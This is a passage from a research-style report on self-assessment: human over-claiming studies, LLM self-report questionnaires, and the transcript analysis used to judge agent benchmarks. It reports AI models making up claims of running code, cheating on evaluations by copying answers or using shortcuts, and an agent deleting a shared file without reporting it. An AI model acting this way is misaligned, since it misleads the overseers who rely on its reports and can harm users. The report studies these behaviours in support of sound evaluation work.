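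Changing how a scale is described can also change how people rate themselves. In *Towards a Theory of Software Development Expertise* (Baltes and Diehl, 2018), developers rated their Java expertise at the start of a survey on a six-point scale with only the ends labelled, "novice" and "expert", and again at the end on a scale of five stages, each with a description. After Baltes and Diehl put both ratings on the same scale, a group of older, experienced developers showed a small but statistically significant increase. Active Java developers showed no statistically significant increase.

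Baltes and Diehl suggest that the experienced group had at first underestimated itself, as highly skilled people sometimes do. That explanation fits their data poorly, because these developers had been programming for 34 years on average but half of them had used Java for a year and a half or less. They may have learned from the descriptions that someone who can program in other languages is no longer a Java novice. Nobody tested their Java, so there is no way to know which rating was more accurate.

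### Equal skill, different ratings

An appendix to *Conditional Endorsement* (Das, Leduc and Guha, 2026) compares Canadians' self-assessments with their measured proficiency. Most of the paper reports how 3,200 AI agents, built with the profiles of survey respondents, reacted to Canada's national AI strategy, but the appendix uses the answers of 10,455 real adults. They took part in an international survey of adult skills in 2022 and 2023, sat tests of literacy, numeracy and problem solving, and then estimated what share of the questions they had answered correctly.

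About 69% chose one of the top two of five bands, which means they thought they had answered more than three-fifths of the questions correctly. Most of them could be right. The public data leave out how many questions each person answered correctly, so we can't tell how many overestimated their scores.

The data do show how well people ranked themselves. In Das and colleagues' statistical model, the effect of proficiency on confidence is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.6, assuming that a continuous level of confidence lies behind the five bands. That is twice the average in the meta-analyses, probably in part because people were asked about a specific test they had just finished, and in part because a whole adult population varies more in ability than the staff of one company. Das and colleagues still call the relationship loose, and people of similar proficiency did spread over several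 bands.

Differential bias is clearest between men and women. A woman's odds of choosing a higher band were a little under half those of a man with the same measured proficiency, after controlling for age, education, effort and several other characteristics. People with a bachelor's degree rated themselves higher than equally proficient people who had stopped at upper secondary school. Many of the weakest performers are missing from the sample because they never reached the question, so the pattern among them could be different.

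*The Gender Gap in Self-Promotion* (Exley and Kessler, 2020) reports experiments with more than 4,000 people in which women described their performance less favourably than equally performing men. The gap remained after everyone had learned exactly how they had done, both in absolute terms and compared with others. It also remained when nobody could gain money from a good self-evaluation, so neither uncertainty about performance nor a financial incentive to boast fully explains it. An employer that promoted people by self-rating would pass over some women for equally skilled men. The same would happen if the employer used a skill-inference system that had learned to predict self-ratings accurately.

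### When a job depends on the answer

Job applicants have a stronger reason to exaggerate than people filling in a form about training needs. Exaggeration is hard to prove, because an employer can seldom check whether a person really has "often" settled disputes in a team. In *Inflation Bias in Self-Assessment Examinations*, Anderson, Warner and Spencer (1984) got around this by asking job applicants about their experience with a list of tasks, some of which were invented. One invented task was "matrixing solvency files", so any applicant who claimed to have done it was wrong.

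Levashina, Morgeson and Campion (2009), in *They Don't Do It Often, But They Do It Well*, studied 17,368 people applying for professional jobs in the US government. A long questionnaire about the applicants' past experience included three bogus items, which described things that don't exist. Applicants knew that the government might verify their answers and could reject or dismiss them for lying, but 24% still claimed at least one of the bogus items.

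| Invented item | Share who claimed it |
|---|---|
| Requesting information with "Form INTL-453" | 2% |
| Solving a budget problem with the "Wentzel Technique" | 9% |
| Avoiding team conflict with "Johnson's Dyadic Approach" | 21% |

Levashina and colleagues count every such claim as faking. That seems fair for the form, which a person has either used or not, but less clearly so for Johnson's approach. An applicant who often defuses arguments by talking to two people at a time might guess that the name refers to this. The budget item asked for supporting details, and in a sample of 50 people who said they used the technique often or very often, 44% left the space for them blank. One wrote, "Don't know what the technique is, but have most likely used it often".

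This exaggeration also distorted the ranking of applicants, because some exaggerated more than others. Applicants who claimed one invented item scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on the rest of the questionnaire than those who claimed none, and about a third of a standard deviation lower on a test of job knowledge. For the 1% who claimed all three, both gaps were over nine-tenths of a standard deviation. The people with the best self-descriptions therefore included a disproportionate number who knew less about the work.

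Asking for evidence reduces exaggeration slightly. *Tell Me Some More* (Levashina, Morgeson and Campion, 2012) reports a field experiment in which 16,304 applicants each answered one extra question, chosen at random from eight. Four of the questions asked for supporting details, and the other four were the same questions without that request. Having to give details lowered the average answer by 0.16 standard deviations. The reduction was 0.27 for things that would be hard to check, such as how often others rely on you under stress, and 0.09 for things an employer could check. Earlier studies with students and paid volunteers had found reductions of up to 0.8.

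Answers to checkable questions were also 0.43 standard deviations lower than those to uncheckable ones. Honesty may not explain all of this difference, because the questions were about different behaviour. People may actually help new coworkers settle in less often than they talk through disagreements. The effect of asking for details is better evidence, since it comes from comparing two versions of the same question.

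Warnings have a similar effect. ITB Academic Tests' *Does faking make personality assessments useless in higher education admissions?* (2026) cites research in which warning applicants about the detection or consequences of faking reduced it by 0.31 standard deviations. It adds that such warnings may make honest but self-critical applicants anxious, and that it is untrue to say all faking will be detected.

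Self-ratings can fall on average without becoming better at distinguishing stronger performers from weaker ones. The 2012 experiment could not test whether they had improved in this way, because it did not measure later performance. *Validity of Self-Assessment* (Fox and Dinur, 1988) did. On the ninth day of a training course, participants rated themselves on qualities related to success in it. Some knew that the researchers would compare their ratings with those of commanders and peers. Both groups' ratings predicted success to some degree, but the ratings of participants who expected the comparison were not consistently better predictors.

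Bogus items can also separate what people know from how readily they claim to know it. In *The Over-Claiming Technique*, Paulhus, Harms and colleagues (2003) asked people to rate how familiar they were with 150 names, events, books and other items, 30 of them invented. In a simplified version, Ines and Tomas just say yes or no to each item.

| | Real items claimed | Invented items claimed | Knowledge | Readiness to claim |
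|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 96 of 120 (80%) | 15 of 30 (50%) | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Tomas | 72 of 120 (60%) | 3 of 30 (10%) | 1.53 | −0.51 |

The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise. Each percentage becomes a *z*-score, its position on a bell curve, and then

knowledge = z(real) − z(invented)

readiness to claim = ½ × [z(real) + z(invented)]

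Ines recognises more real items, but she is much worse at telling them from fakes. In a preliminary study of 44 students, the knowledge score correlated 0.48 with an IQ test, and the readiness score correlated 0.40 with how knowledgeable the students thought they were. Paulhus and colleagues also found that the index of over-claiming remained valid when people knew about the fakes or were told to make a good impression.

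This corrects the ranking as well as the average, which neither warnings nor a flat deduction can do. But it measures whether people have heard of something, so a person who can tell every real Java library from every invented one might still write bad Java.

### Models filling in questionnaires

Most studies of models' self-reports concern tendencies, such as caution or anxiety, rather than skills. They are still useful here because they test whether a model's answers about itself predict its behaviour.

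Meyer, Garcia and Wulff consider a more basic possibility, that the answers depend on the format of the scale and hardly at all on the question. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026), they gave 56 models a standard personality inventory and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. The inventory measures each trait with items worded in opposite directions. For neuroticism, one item is "I worry about things" and another is "I keep my cool". An anxious person should agree with the first and disagree with the second. Someone who tends to choose high numbers whatever the question will agree with both.

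On a scale from 1 to 5, with a midpoint of 3, the two influences are easy to separate:

trait = 3 + ½ × (average on worry items − average on calm items)

response bias = ½ × (average on worry items + average on calm items) − 3

A person who answers 4 to the worry items and 2 to the calm ones has a trait score of 4 and no bias. A model that answers 4 to both has a trait score of 3, the middle of the scale, and a bias of 1. If the questionnaire contained only worry items, the person and the model would look equally neurotic.

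Across the five personality traits, response bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models, compared with 9–16% of the variation between people. Five of the models answered every item with the same number. Some models preferred high numbers and others low ones, so the bias isn't a general tendency to agree.

These percentages describe differences between models, not how much of any one answer is bias. The share would also be high if models had a normal amount of bias but very similar personalities, and Meyer and colleagues found that the models' trait scores bunched around the midpoint. Of the 56 models, 46 were open-weight, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The ten proprietary models were less biased, and on two of the five traits their typical bias was no larger than a typical person's. The best current models may be even less biased.

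A skill questionnaire made up only of statements such as "I am good at finding faults in code" cannot separate skill from a tendency to choose high numbers. It also needs statements such as "I often fix the symptom and miss the cause", which a skilled respondent would rate low.

A personality test designed for humans might be the wrong test for a machine. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) therefore wrote 300 new items about model behaviour, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. Their answers formed five consistent groups, including guardedness, deference and verbosity, and all five passed the usual reliability checks. Contreras then collected 2,500 responses to ordinary user requests, and 151 people rated a sample of them for the same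 five tendencies.

Models' descriptions of themselves had an average correlation of 0.09 with human ratings of their behaviour (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18). Noise in the human ratings is not enough to explain this, because a perfect self-report could still have reached correlations of 0.55 to 0.78. The correlation was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, although models that described themselves as wordy did not reliably write more words. For guardedness, which people rated most reliably, it was −0.14. With only 25 models, the correlations for single tendencies are very uncertain, but the average is low enough to rule out a strong connection overall. Asking about the same tendency with a direct statement and with a short scenario produced unrelated rankings of the models.

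Contreras also had three language models rate the behaviour. For responsiveness, which roughly means being an engaged and adaptable assistant, the self-reports correlated 0.53 with the models' ratings and only 0.18 with people's ratings. Only one statistical test supports this difference, and it only just reached significance. But the difference is what we would expect if models apply similar standards for how a good assistant sounds. A developer who checked self-reports only against another model's ratings would conclude that the self-reports were a good measure of behaviour.

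*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) gave 17 models established tests of sexism, racism and moral values, followed by related tasks. The models wrote reference letters for men and women, recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white users, and advised people with moral dilemmas. The test scores were related to one another much as they are in people, which would normally count as convergent evidence, but they did not match the models' behaviour on the tasks. For sexism and racism, models with better test scores sometimes behaved worse.

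### Predicting success and reporting it

A more direct way to ask a model about its skill is to show it a task, ask how likely it is to succeed, and then let it try. Inflation is the average prediction minus the actual success rate. The human studies mostly rank people, but here ranking means checking whether the model gives higher probabilities to the tasks it goes on to complete. A model's predictions could separate its easy tasks from its hard ones very well and still be useless for comparing it with other models.

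*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that every model tested was overconfident, but that most were better than chance at telling the tasks they would complete from the ones they would fail. Newer and larger models were not generally better at this, although Anthropic's Claude models improved from one version to the next. On tasks with many steps, several models became more overconfident as they went along. After seeing records of their own failures, only some models lowered their predictions and made better decisions about which tasks to attempt.

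Kaddour and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked coding agents to estimate the probability of success before, during and after the work. In one case, an agent that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate. Agents tended to distinguish successes from failures slightly better before starting than when reviewing the finished work, even though they had far more information by then. Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs produced the most realistic estimates.

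If an agent's confidence is known to be 55 points too high, a user can subtract 55, as long as the tasks stay similar. As with the four engineers, this correction doesn't change the ranking. To decide which of ten repairs to check by hand, a user needs the agent's confidence to be lower for the bad ones.

An agent's report that it has finished a task is also a self-assessment, and the one users see most often. *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025), by the AI research laboratory Transluce, describes how an early version of OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run code on a laptop it did not have. When users questioned such claims, the model often made up further claims to defend them.

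OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) includes what is effectively a bogus-item test. OpenAI removed the charts from questions about charts. The o3 model still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. On impossible coding tasks, the rate of deceptive answers fell from about 47% for o3 to about 17% for GPT-5. Both models are more than a year old, so the rates are weak evidence about current models, but drops this large suggest that a developer can train much of this behaviour away.

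### Inflation without a motive

Levashina and colleagues use a model of faking in which a person must be willing and able to fake and must have the opportunity. Ability and opportunity apply fairly easily to AI. A language model can write a plausible account of work it never did, and it has the opportunity to do so whenever nobody checks the account.

People and models overstate their abilities for different reasons. Applicants exaggerate to get jobs, and people also like to think well of themselves. A model has no salary to gain, and there is no good evidence that it has self-esteem to protect. Training is a simpler explanation for a model's false claims. If the people or programs that grade its answers during training often accept "all tests pass" without running the tests, training makes the model more likely to write that sentence whether or not it is true. Much of the text that models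 learn from was also written by people who had finished what they were describing, which may lead models to report unfinished work as done.

The remedies therefore need to be tested again on models. To the extent that warning applicants works, it works because they have something to lose. The same warning in a prompt might change what a model writes, but only an experiment can show whether it makes the model's reports more accurate. Asking for supporting details is also weaker, because a model can invent them with almost none of the effort a person needs. Direct checking, such as running the tests, opening the file or removing the chart, carries over best.

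### What users say AI does for them

People can also misjudge how much an AI system improves their own performance, and even whether it does. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran a randomised trial in 2025 with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI.

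A task that would take 100 minutes without the software would take 119 minutes with it, but feel like 80. The developers had no reason to exaggerate the software's benefits. But nobody experiences the same task both with and without the software, so they had to compare what happened with what they imagined would have happened without it.

METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that developers from the original trial now took about 18% less time with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. METR considered these figures unreliable and thought they probably understated the time saved, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others withheld the tasks for which they most wanted to use it. Tools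 have improved greatly since then, so neither trial shows how much time AI saves today. The 2025 trial did show that experienced professionals can badly misjudge AI's effect on their speed, even right after doing the work.

*AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain about their use of AI. On average, they said it saved them nearly seven hours a week. That figure may be accurate, but the survey had no comparison group, and METR's developers got the same kind of estimate wrong. METR's results can't sensibly be used to correct the figure, because a 39-point error among 16 programmers in 2025 is no basis for estimating the error among scientists in 2026.

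About 41% of the scientists also said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. This is still self-report, but scientists can count their untested hypotheses, whereas to estimate hours saved they have to guess how long the work would have taken without AI. The backlog figures also mean that even an accurate count of hours saved would not show how much more research gets finished. To find out, a laboratory could randomly choose which analyses its staff do with AI and record how long each one takes until somebody has checked the result.

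## How capabilities are read from AI transcripts

An agent's claim to have finished a task is weak evidence, but evaluators rarely have to rely on it because the testing software can record what the agent read, wrote and did. A benchmark usually reduces this record, called a *transcript* or log, to a single mark of pass or fail. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that nobody should trust such marks without looking at the logs.

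### What a transcript contains

A full transcript starts with everything the agent receives before it acts: the task, its tools, the conditions for stopping and any standing instructions from the model's developer. The model then writes some text, often including its reasoning, and calls a tool such as a search engine or a file editor. It reads the tool's result or error message before taking its next step. This loop may repeat a few times or thousands of times, depending on the agent. The transcript ends with the final submission and the grading. Kirgis and colleagues want the log to include the grader's rubric and decision, because graders also make mistakes.

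No employer has records as complete as an AI transcript. Ines's ticket system recorded only part of her work, whereas an agent acts through tools that the evaluator can log. The main thing a transcript leaves out is the computation inside the model, which the written reasoning may describe poorly.

A pass-or-fail mark leaves out almost everything a transcript shows about how an AI system carried out a task. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, describe the same problem in recruitment software, where scores for the final output hide failures in earlier steps.

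### One pass and one failure

In the hypothetical test where a model repaired 68 of 100 faulty programs, program 12 is a shop that charges some customers twice. The model reads the code, tries two repairs that don't work, and then searches more of the project's files. It comes across a later version of the program in which the developers had already corrected the fault. It copies the correction, the tests pass, and the grader records a success.

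Program 57 is a calendar that shows meetings an hour late. By the ninth step, the model has traced the fault to summer time and written a plausible fix. It tries to run the tests, but they need a package that the benchmark's designers forgot to install. The model uses up its remaining steps looking for the package and never submits anything, so the grader records a failure.

Suppose somebody reads all 100 transcripts and finds 12 passes like program 12 and 9 failures like program 57. The model has then demonstrated 56 repairs, and 23 of the failures are its own. The other 21 runs don't show whether it could have done the job, so its score on a fair test would have been between 56 and 77. Counting the 12 copied repairs as failures would be wrong, because the model might have found its own repairs if there had been nothing to copy.

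### From a score to a decision to deploy

Kirgis and colleagues read hundreds of logs, compared their findings with reports from groups that test frontier models, and sorted the problems by the inference each one undermines.

| Inference | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| From score to capability | The score is too high | Web agents found the benchmark's own answers online |
| From score to capability | The score is too low | A scoring bug lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's result on HCAST, a set of software tasks, by 16% |
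| From capability to usefulness | Real work has obstacles or standards that the test lacks, or the reverse | Pop-ups and CAPTCHAs hold web agents back even as their other abilities improve |
| From capability to safe use | The final mark hides a harmful step | Agents refunded or charged customers more than double the right amount |

They call the first inference internal validity and the second external validity. The boundary between the two depends on the claim. If a benchmark is meant to measure a model's general hacking ability, a budget that cuts the agent off early makes the score too low. If the claim is only about that model with that budget, the score is right, and the remaining question is whether real users will have the same budget. Usefulness also includes quality that the tests don't measure, since a project's maintainers may reject code that passes.

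They advise evaluators to choose one of these inferences before reading logs, because the choice determines which errors matter. Someone looking for agents that delete databases must not miss any, but can dismiss the few false alarms by hand. Someone estimating how much tool errors lower scores needs both misses and false alarms to be rare. The evaluator then checks that the log includes what the question requires. For instance, judging whether an agent broke the rules requires the full instructions. Next, the evaluator writes a rubric that narrows a vague question, such as "did the agent cheat?", to a set of conditions. People should check the rubric on transcripts that nobody used in writing it.

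The last step is to compare the labels with the results. If almost all the shortcuts occur in runs that failed anyway, they have not inflated the score. Suppose 12 of the 100 debugging runs hit a missing package and 3 of those 12 pass, while 65 of the other 88 pass. The success rates are 25% and 74%, and dividing the first by the second gives a *risk ratio* of 0.34. The missing packages may not be the cause of this gap, because harder programs may also need more packages. Installing the packages and running the test again can show whether their absence lowers performance. Researchers at Transluce did this for one cybersecurity test and, according to Kirgis and colleagues, performance rose by 10%.

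### Half of an airline benchmark

Kirgis and colleagues tried out their method on τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark from the company Sierra. An agent plays a customer service representative. It talks to a customer, played by another model, looks up and changes bookings in a database, and has to follow a written policy. There are 50 tasks, and the usual score is pass^5, the share of tasks that an agent gets right five times out of five. For an agent that makes *n* attempts at each task and succeeds in *c* of them, the general formula is

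pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *c*. With exactly five attempts, a task counts as 1 if all five succeed and as 0 otherwise. This is a severe standard, since an agent with an 80% chance of success on every attempt would score only about 33% (0.8⁵).

The researchers first looked for tasks that almost every agent failed or that more capable agents failed more often than less capable ones. Two language models then read the logs, and people checked every task by hand. They judged 25 of the 50 tasks to be faulty. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the airline's policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbids, so an agent that obeyed the policy failed. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Removing these tasks raised the average pass^5 of 13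 models from 20.8% to 40.0%.

Kirgis and colleagues write that the benchmark under-elicited performance by nearly 50%, because the original score of 20.8% is 48% lower than the corrected score of 40.0%. "Elicitation" usually means getting more out of a model with better prompts or tools, but here the models did nothing new. The score nearly doubled because removing the 25 faulty tasks halved the total. The average model reliably completed 10.4 of the original 50 tasks and 10 of the remaining 25, so it reliably completed only about 0.4 of the faulty ones.

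The size of the increase is no evidence that the tasks were faulty, because removing tasks that models fail raises their average whatever the reason for the failures. Better evidence comes from a team at Amazon that had already checked the same benchmark by hand. It flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which Kirgis and colleagues also flagged. The two teams agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks, compared with about 25 expected by chance. The benchmark clearly had serious faults, but the corrected 40.0% depends on several tasks that careful reviewers disagree about. That figure also doesn't show how the models would do on repaired versions of the removed tasks.

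The logs also showed a difference between models that no correction of the score would have revealed. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer was told to press for an exception to the policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Both models are old now, but an airline choosing between two current models with equal scores would still want to know about a difference like this.

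### Whether logs are necessary

Kirgis and colleagues argue that writing better tasks is not enough, because benchmark designers cannot foresee every shortcut, especially as agents become more capable. Their case study only partly supports this. A careful reader could have found the nine conflicts by comparing the policy with the answer key, without running an agent, and the logs mainly helped by showing where to look. An audit of 168 benchmarks is better support. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, report that when auditors added transcripts for some of the benchmarks, they found more major problems than by inspecting the benchmark materials alone.

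Whether the copied repair to program 12 should count depends on whether the developer claims that the model can work out repairs or only that it can deliver them. Some hold that only results matter, so an agent that succeeds in an unexpected way should get credit. But benchmarks are used to predict performance elsewhere, and a success that depends on a quirk of the test may not recur. This objection applies to program 12 if customers have no corrected version of their code for the model to copy. However, many real faults do have a published fix, and an engineer who looks for it first is doing the job well.

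A more practical worry is that language models will do most of the reading, so their errors will replace the benchmark's errors. Kirgis and colleagues plausibly answer that looking for one behaviour in a log is much easier than carrying out the task, but they judged 12 of the 35 τ-Bench tasks that GPT-5 flagged to be sound. Checking 35 tasks by hand is feasible, so their answer holds as long as people do the checking. They also say that reading a few logs closely is worth more than paying for extra runs, but offer no measurement of this.

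### How often agents take shortcuts

Because an agent can break rules without inflating its score, and the reverse, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, ask separately whether the benchmark left a shortcut open, whether the agent used it, and whether the grader gave credit for the result. An agent that opens a hidden file but ignores its contents has not inflated its score. In contrast, one benchmark gave full marks for an empty submission, which involved no strategy.

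Shao and colleagues had a language model apply these questions to 2,385 transcripts from 15 benchmarks. The model found an inflated result in 67.0% of the transcripts from Frontier Science, a set of research questions, and in 66.7% of those from AutoLab. No other benchmark exceeded 21.7%, and five had no cases. The overall total of 431 cases, or 18%, means little because 331 came from Frontier Science and five benchmarks included only transcripts already selected as suspicious.

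The Frontier Science transcripts all came from successful runs. Two models passed 494 of 960 attempts, or 51%, but only 17% of attempts were passes in which the judge found no problem. In most of the other passes, the model had found the paper behind the question and copied its solution. This undermines the claim that the models can derive such results, though a scientist who only needed the answer would be right to look it up.

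Shao and colleagues could compare scores with and without a shortcut in five cases. The shortcut added between 0.45 and 1.00 to the score, on a scale from 0 to 1. These cases show how large the inflation can be, but they are too small and selective a sample to show its typical size.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that 22 models passed a set of cybersecurity tasks 41.5% of the time on average, or 26.1% if passes that involved cheating are not counted. As with program 12, the models might have scored above the lower figure with the shortcuts closed, because some might have succeeded honestly. Their ability on these tasks probably lies between the two figures. Telling the models not to cheat reduced cheating a good deal but did not eliminate it.

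The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that every model it had checked tried to cheat in some of its cybersecurity tests. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, more capable models did not cheat consistently more or less than weaker ones, which suggests that training methods matter more than ability. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, also shows very large differences between models, and its test for cheating covers 20 of them. The rates below for the two Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from a Ukrainian news report on the tracker, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

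| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Each rate is an average over 25 scenarios. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others scores 4%, and so does a model that cheats in one out of every 25 runs of each scenario. A customer could avoid the first model's cheating by not using it for that kind of task, but this wouldn't work for the second model.

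Gray Swan also uses a broad definition of cheating. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. Many people would call that reckless rather than dishonest. AISI counts attempts whether or not they succeed, and Shao and colleagues count only shortcuts that earned credit, so the three sets of rates are not comparable.

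A model's cheating rate is an indicator of its disposition to cheat, which nobody can observe. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) relays the view that cheating on minor tasks is a warning about major ones. Research that Anthropic published in August 2026 offers some support for this view. According to InternetUA's summary, models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. But a developer can also train a model to avoid the particular shortcuts that testers look for, and a low cheating rate on 25 scenarios would not distinguish such a model from one that is generally honest.

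### Failures that are not inability

A model that declines a task usually gets the same mark as a model that cannot do it. Mohl and colleagues describe a review in which AISI researchers examined 6,390 transcripts and found a model that had refused about 30% of its tasks. It had refused through the submission tool, so the grader received refusals instead of answers. Kirgis and colleagues call it a hard refusal when a model openly declines, and a soft refusal when it stops working without explanation. Soft refusals are harder to spot because they look like giving up.

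Suppose a model solves 42 out of 100 tasks and refuses 30, so it solves 60% of the tasks it attempts. The right figure depends on who is using it. For a customer, a refusal is as useless as a wrong answer, so 42% is fair. An evaluator who wants to know whether criminals could use the model to attack computers should not count refusals as inability, because somebody may find a way round them. But 60% may overstate the model's ability if it tends to refuse the harder tasks.

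Broken tools raise the same problem on a larger scale. Kirgis and colleagues report that tool errors account for half or more of the failed tasks in many agent benchmarks. Some of these errors show a lack of skill, since using tools properly is part of the job, but others, such as a missing package, do not.

### Reading human skill from conversations

Transcripts also record what people do with AI, and Anthropic (2026) used them to estimate how skilfully people use its model, Claude. Its AI Fluency Index starts from a list of 24 behaviours that professors Rick Dakan and Joseph Feller developed with the company. Only 11 can appear in a chat, among them clarifying a goal, specifying a format and questioning the model's reasoning. The other 13, such as being honest about AI's part in a piece of work, happen outside the chat, and Anthropic thinks some of them are among the most important.

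Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each of the 11 behaviours appeared in each of 9,830 conversations from a single week. In 85.7% of the conversations, the user built on earlier replies to refine the work, which Anthropic calls iteration. These conversations showed an average of 2.67 other behaviours, compared with 1.33 in the rest. Anthropic advises users to stay in the conversation and treat the first response as a starting point.

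A longer conversation gives people more opportunities to do anything at all. Suppose every user is equally skilled, and each message has a 5% chance of showing any one of the ten other behaviours. The expected number of behaviours in a conversation of *m* messages is then

10 × (1 − 0.95ᵐ)

which is 1.4 for three messages and 2.6 for six. The gap between these imaginary users is almost the same as Anthropic's, although they do not differ in skill. Anthropic acknowledges that its results are correlations and that task complexity could lie behind them, but it does not report figures adjusted for length.

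Users who iterated were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning as those who did not, and conversation length alone cannot easily explain this difference. In this simple model, doubling the number of messages can at most double the chance that a behaviour appears, so iterative conversations would have to be at least 5.6 times as long as the others. The definitions probably also contribute. Someone who challenges a reply and asks for a better one is already iterating, so the classifiers can count one message as both behaviours.

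Counting behaviours can also penalise skill. If Tomas writes a thorough request and gets what he needs after one small correction, his conversation may show fewer behaviours than that of a colleague who starts with a vague one and spends an hour correcting the results.

Transcripts also miss the checking that users do outside the chat. When conversations produced code, documents or other finished items, users were more likely to clarify their goal (by 14.7 percentage points) and less likely to check facts (by 3.7) or question the reasoning (by 3.1). Anthropic suggests that polished work may discourage scrutiny, but also that people may have tested the code or shown the draft to a colleague. A user who asks Claude whether a program is correct gets credit in the index, while one who runs the program does not, even though running it is the better check.

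Anthropic tested the reliability of its sample by comparing results across days and languages. Most behaviours varied by one to five points from day to day, and by three points or fewer across six languages. Anthropic took this to suggest that the patterns reflect consistent habits. But a daily average over about 1,400 conversations will be steady for almost any measure, including the share of conversations that contain a question mark. Unrecorded checking and the effect of length are also present every day and in every language, much as Ines's easy queue raised her score in every half-year. Because skill belongs to people, a proper test of reliability would check whether the same person's conversations get similar scores in different weeks.

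### Checking the automated reader

In nearly all these studies, a language model read the transcripts. The usual way to validate such a reader is to compare its labels with people's. *Precision* is the share of its flags that are correct, and *recall* is the share of real cases that it flags. Shao and colleagues labelled 53 Frontier Science transcripts by hand. Their judge caught 29 of the 38 runs that had copied a solution, a recall of 0.76, and wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 that had derived one, which gives a precision of 0.94. (In the other three, the model had answered from memory.)

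That precision would not carry over to a benchmark where copying is rare. If 20 runs in 1,000 involved copying and the judge made errors at the same rates, it would catch about 15 of the 20 and wrongly flag about 163 of the other 980, so more than nine flags in ten would be false. The false-flag rate used here, two errors in 12, is a very rough estimate, and the true rate must be much lower on some benchmarks, since the judge flagged none of 300 transcripts from one of them. Even so, an evaluator cannot assume that a judge's precision on one benchmark will hold on another.

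Having people check every flag a tool raises removes false alarms, but it doesn't find the cases the tool missed. NIST, the US standards agency, checked flags this way when it reviewed its own past logs, and warned that its tool could still have missed cheating. AISI likewise calls its figures lower bounds, even though it tested its monitor against known examples of cheating.

Reviewers who know what the software concluded may not be an independent check. Mohl and colleagues built scanners for four kinds of flaw: access to the answers, broken tools, tasks that a model could pass by guessing, and unclear answer formats. For the final test, people graded 742 transcripts with the scanners' output in front of them, like the Johnson & Johnson employees who saw the model's score before giving their own. They were shown the output because some of the flaws were difficult or impossible for people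 to find unaided. A second group that had not seen the output would have shown how much it swayed the first. The scanners found real faults in five widely used benchmarks but missed others, and their accuracy varied between benchmarks, kinds of flaw and scanner models.

Finding no flaws is informative only if the reader checks enough transcripts. If 5% of transcripts contain a flaw and a scanner detects half of those, each transcript has a 2.5% chance of being flagged. The chance that none of *n* transcripts is flagged is 0.975ⁿ, which falls below 5% at about 120 transcripts. For human reviewers who notice 80% of flaws, the number is about 75. Mohl and colleagues recommend these sample sizes for ruling out a flaw rate of 5% or more.

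Automated readers do best when the behaviour is explicit. In *Large language model evaluation and feedback of transcribed simulated physician-patient verbal interactions*, ChatGPT and Gemini judged whether a physician had obtained particular facts about a patient's history. The models agreed closely with a human rater (Cohen's kappa 0.84 to 0.89). They agreed less on diagnostic reasoning and counselling, which take more interpretation. Anthropic does not report comparing its 11 classifiers with human labels. If they follow the same pattern, they are more reliable at detecting when a user specified a format than when a user identified missing context.

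Consistency is easier to achieve than agreement with other measures. In *Evaluating Large Language Model–Derived Outputs as Psychological Measures*, GPT-5.2 extracted psychological features from the daily voice recordings of 279 call centre workers. Repeated extractions were almost identical, with an average reliability of 0.987, but the features' agreement with those from an established word-counting tool varied with what was being measured.

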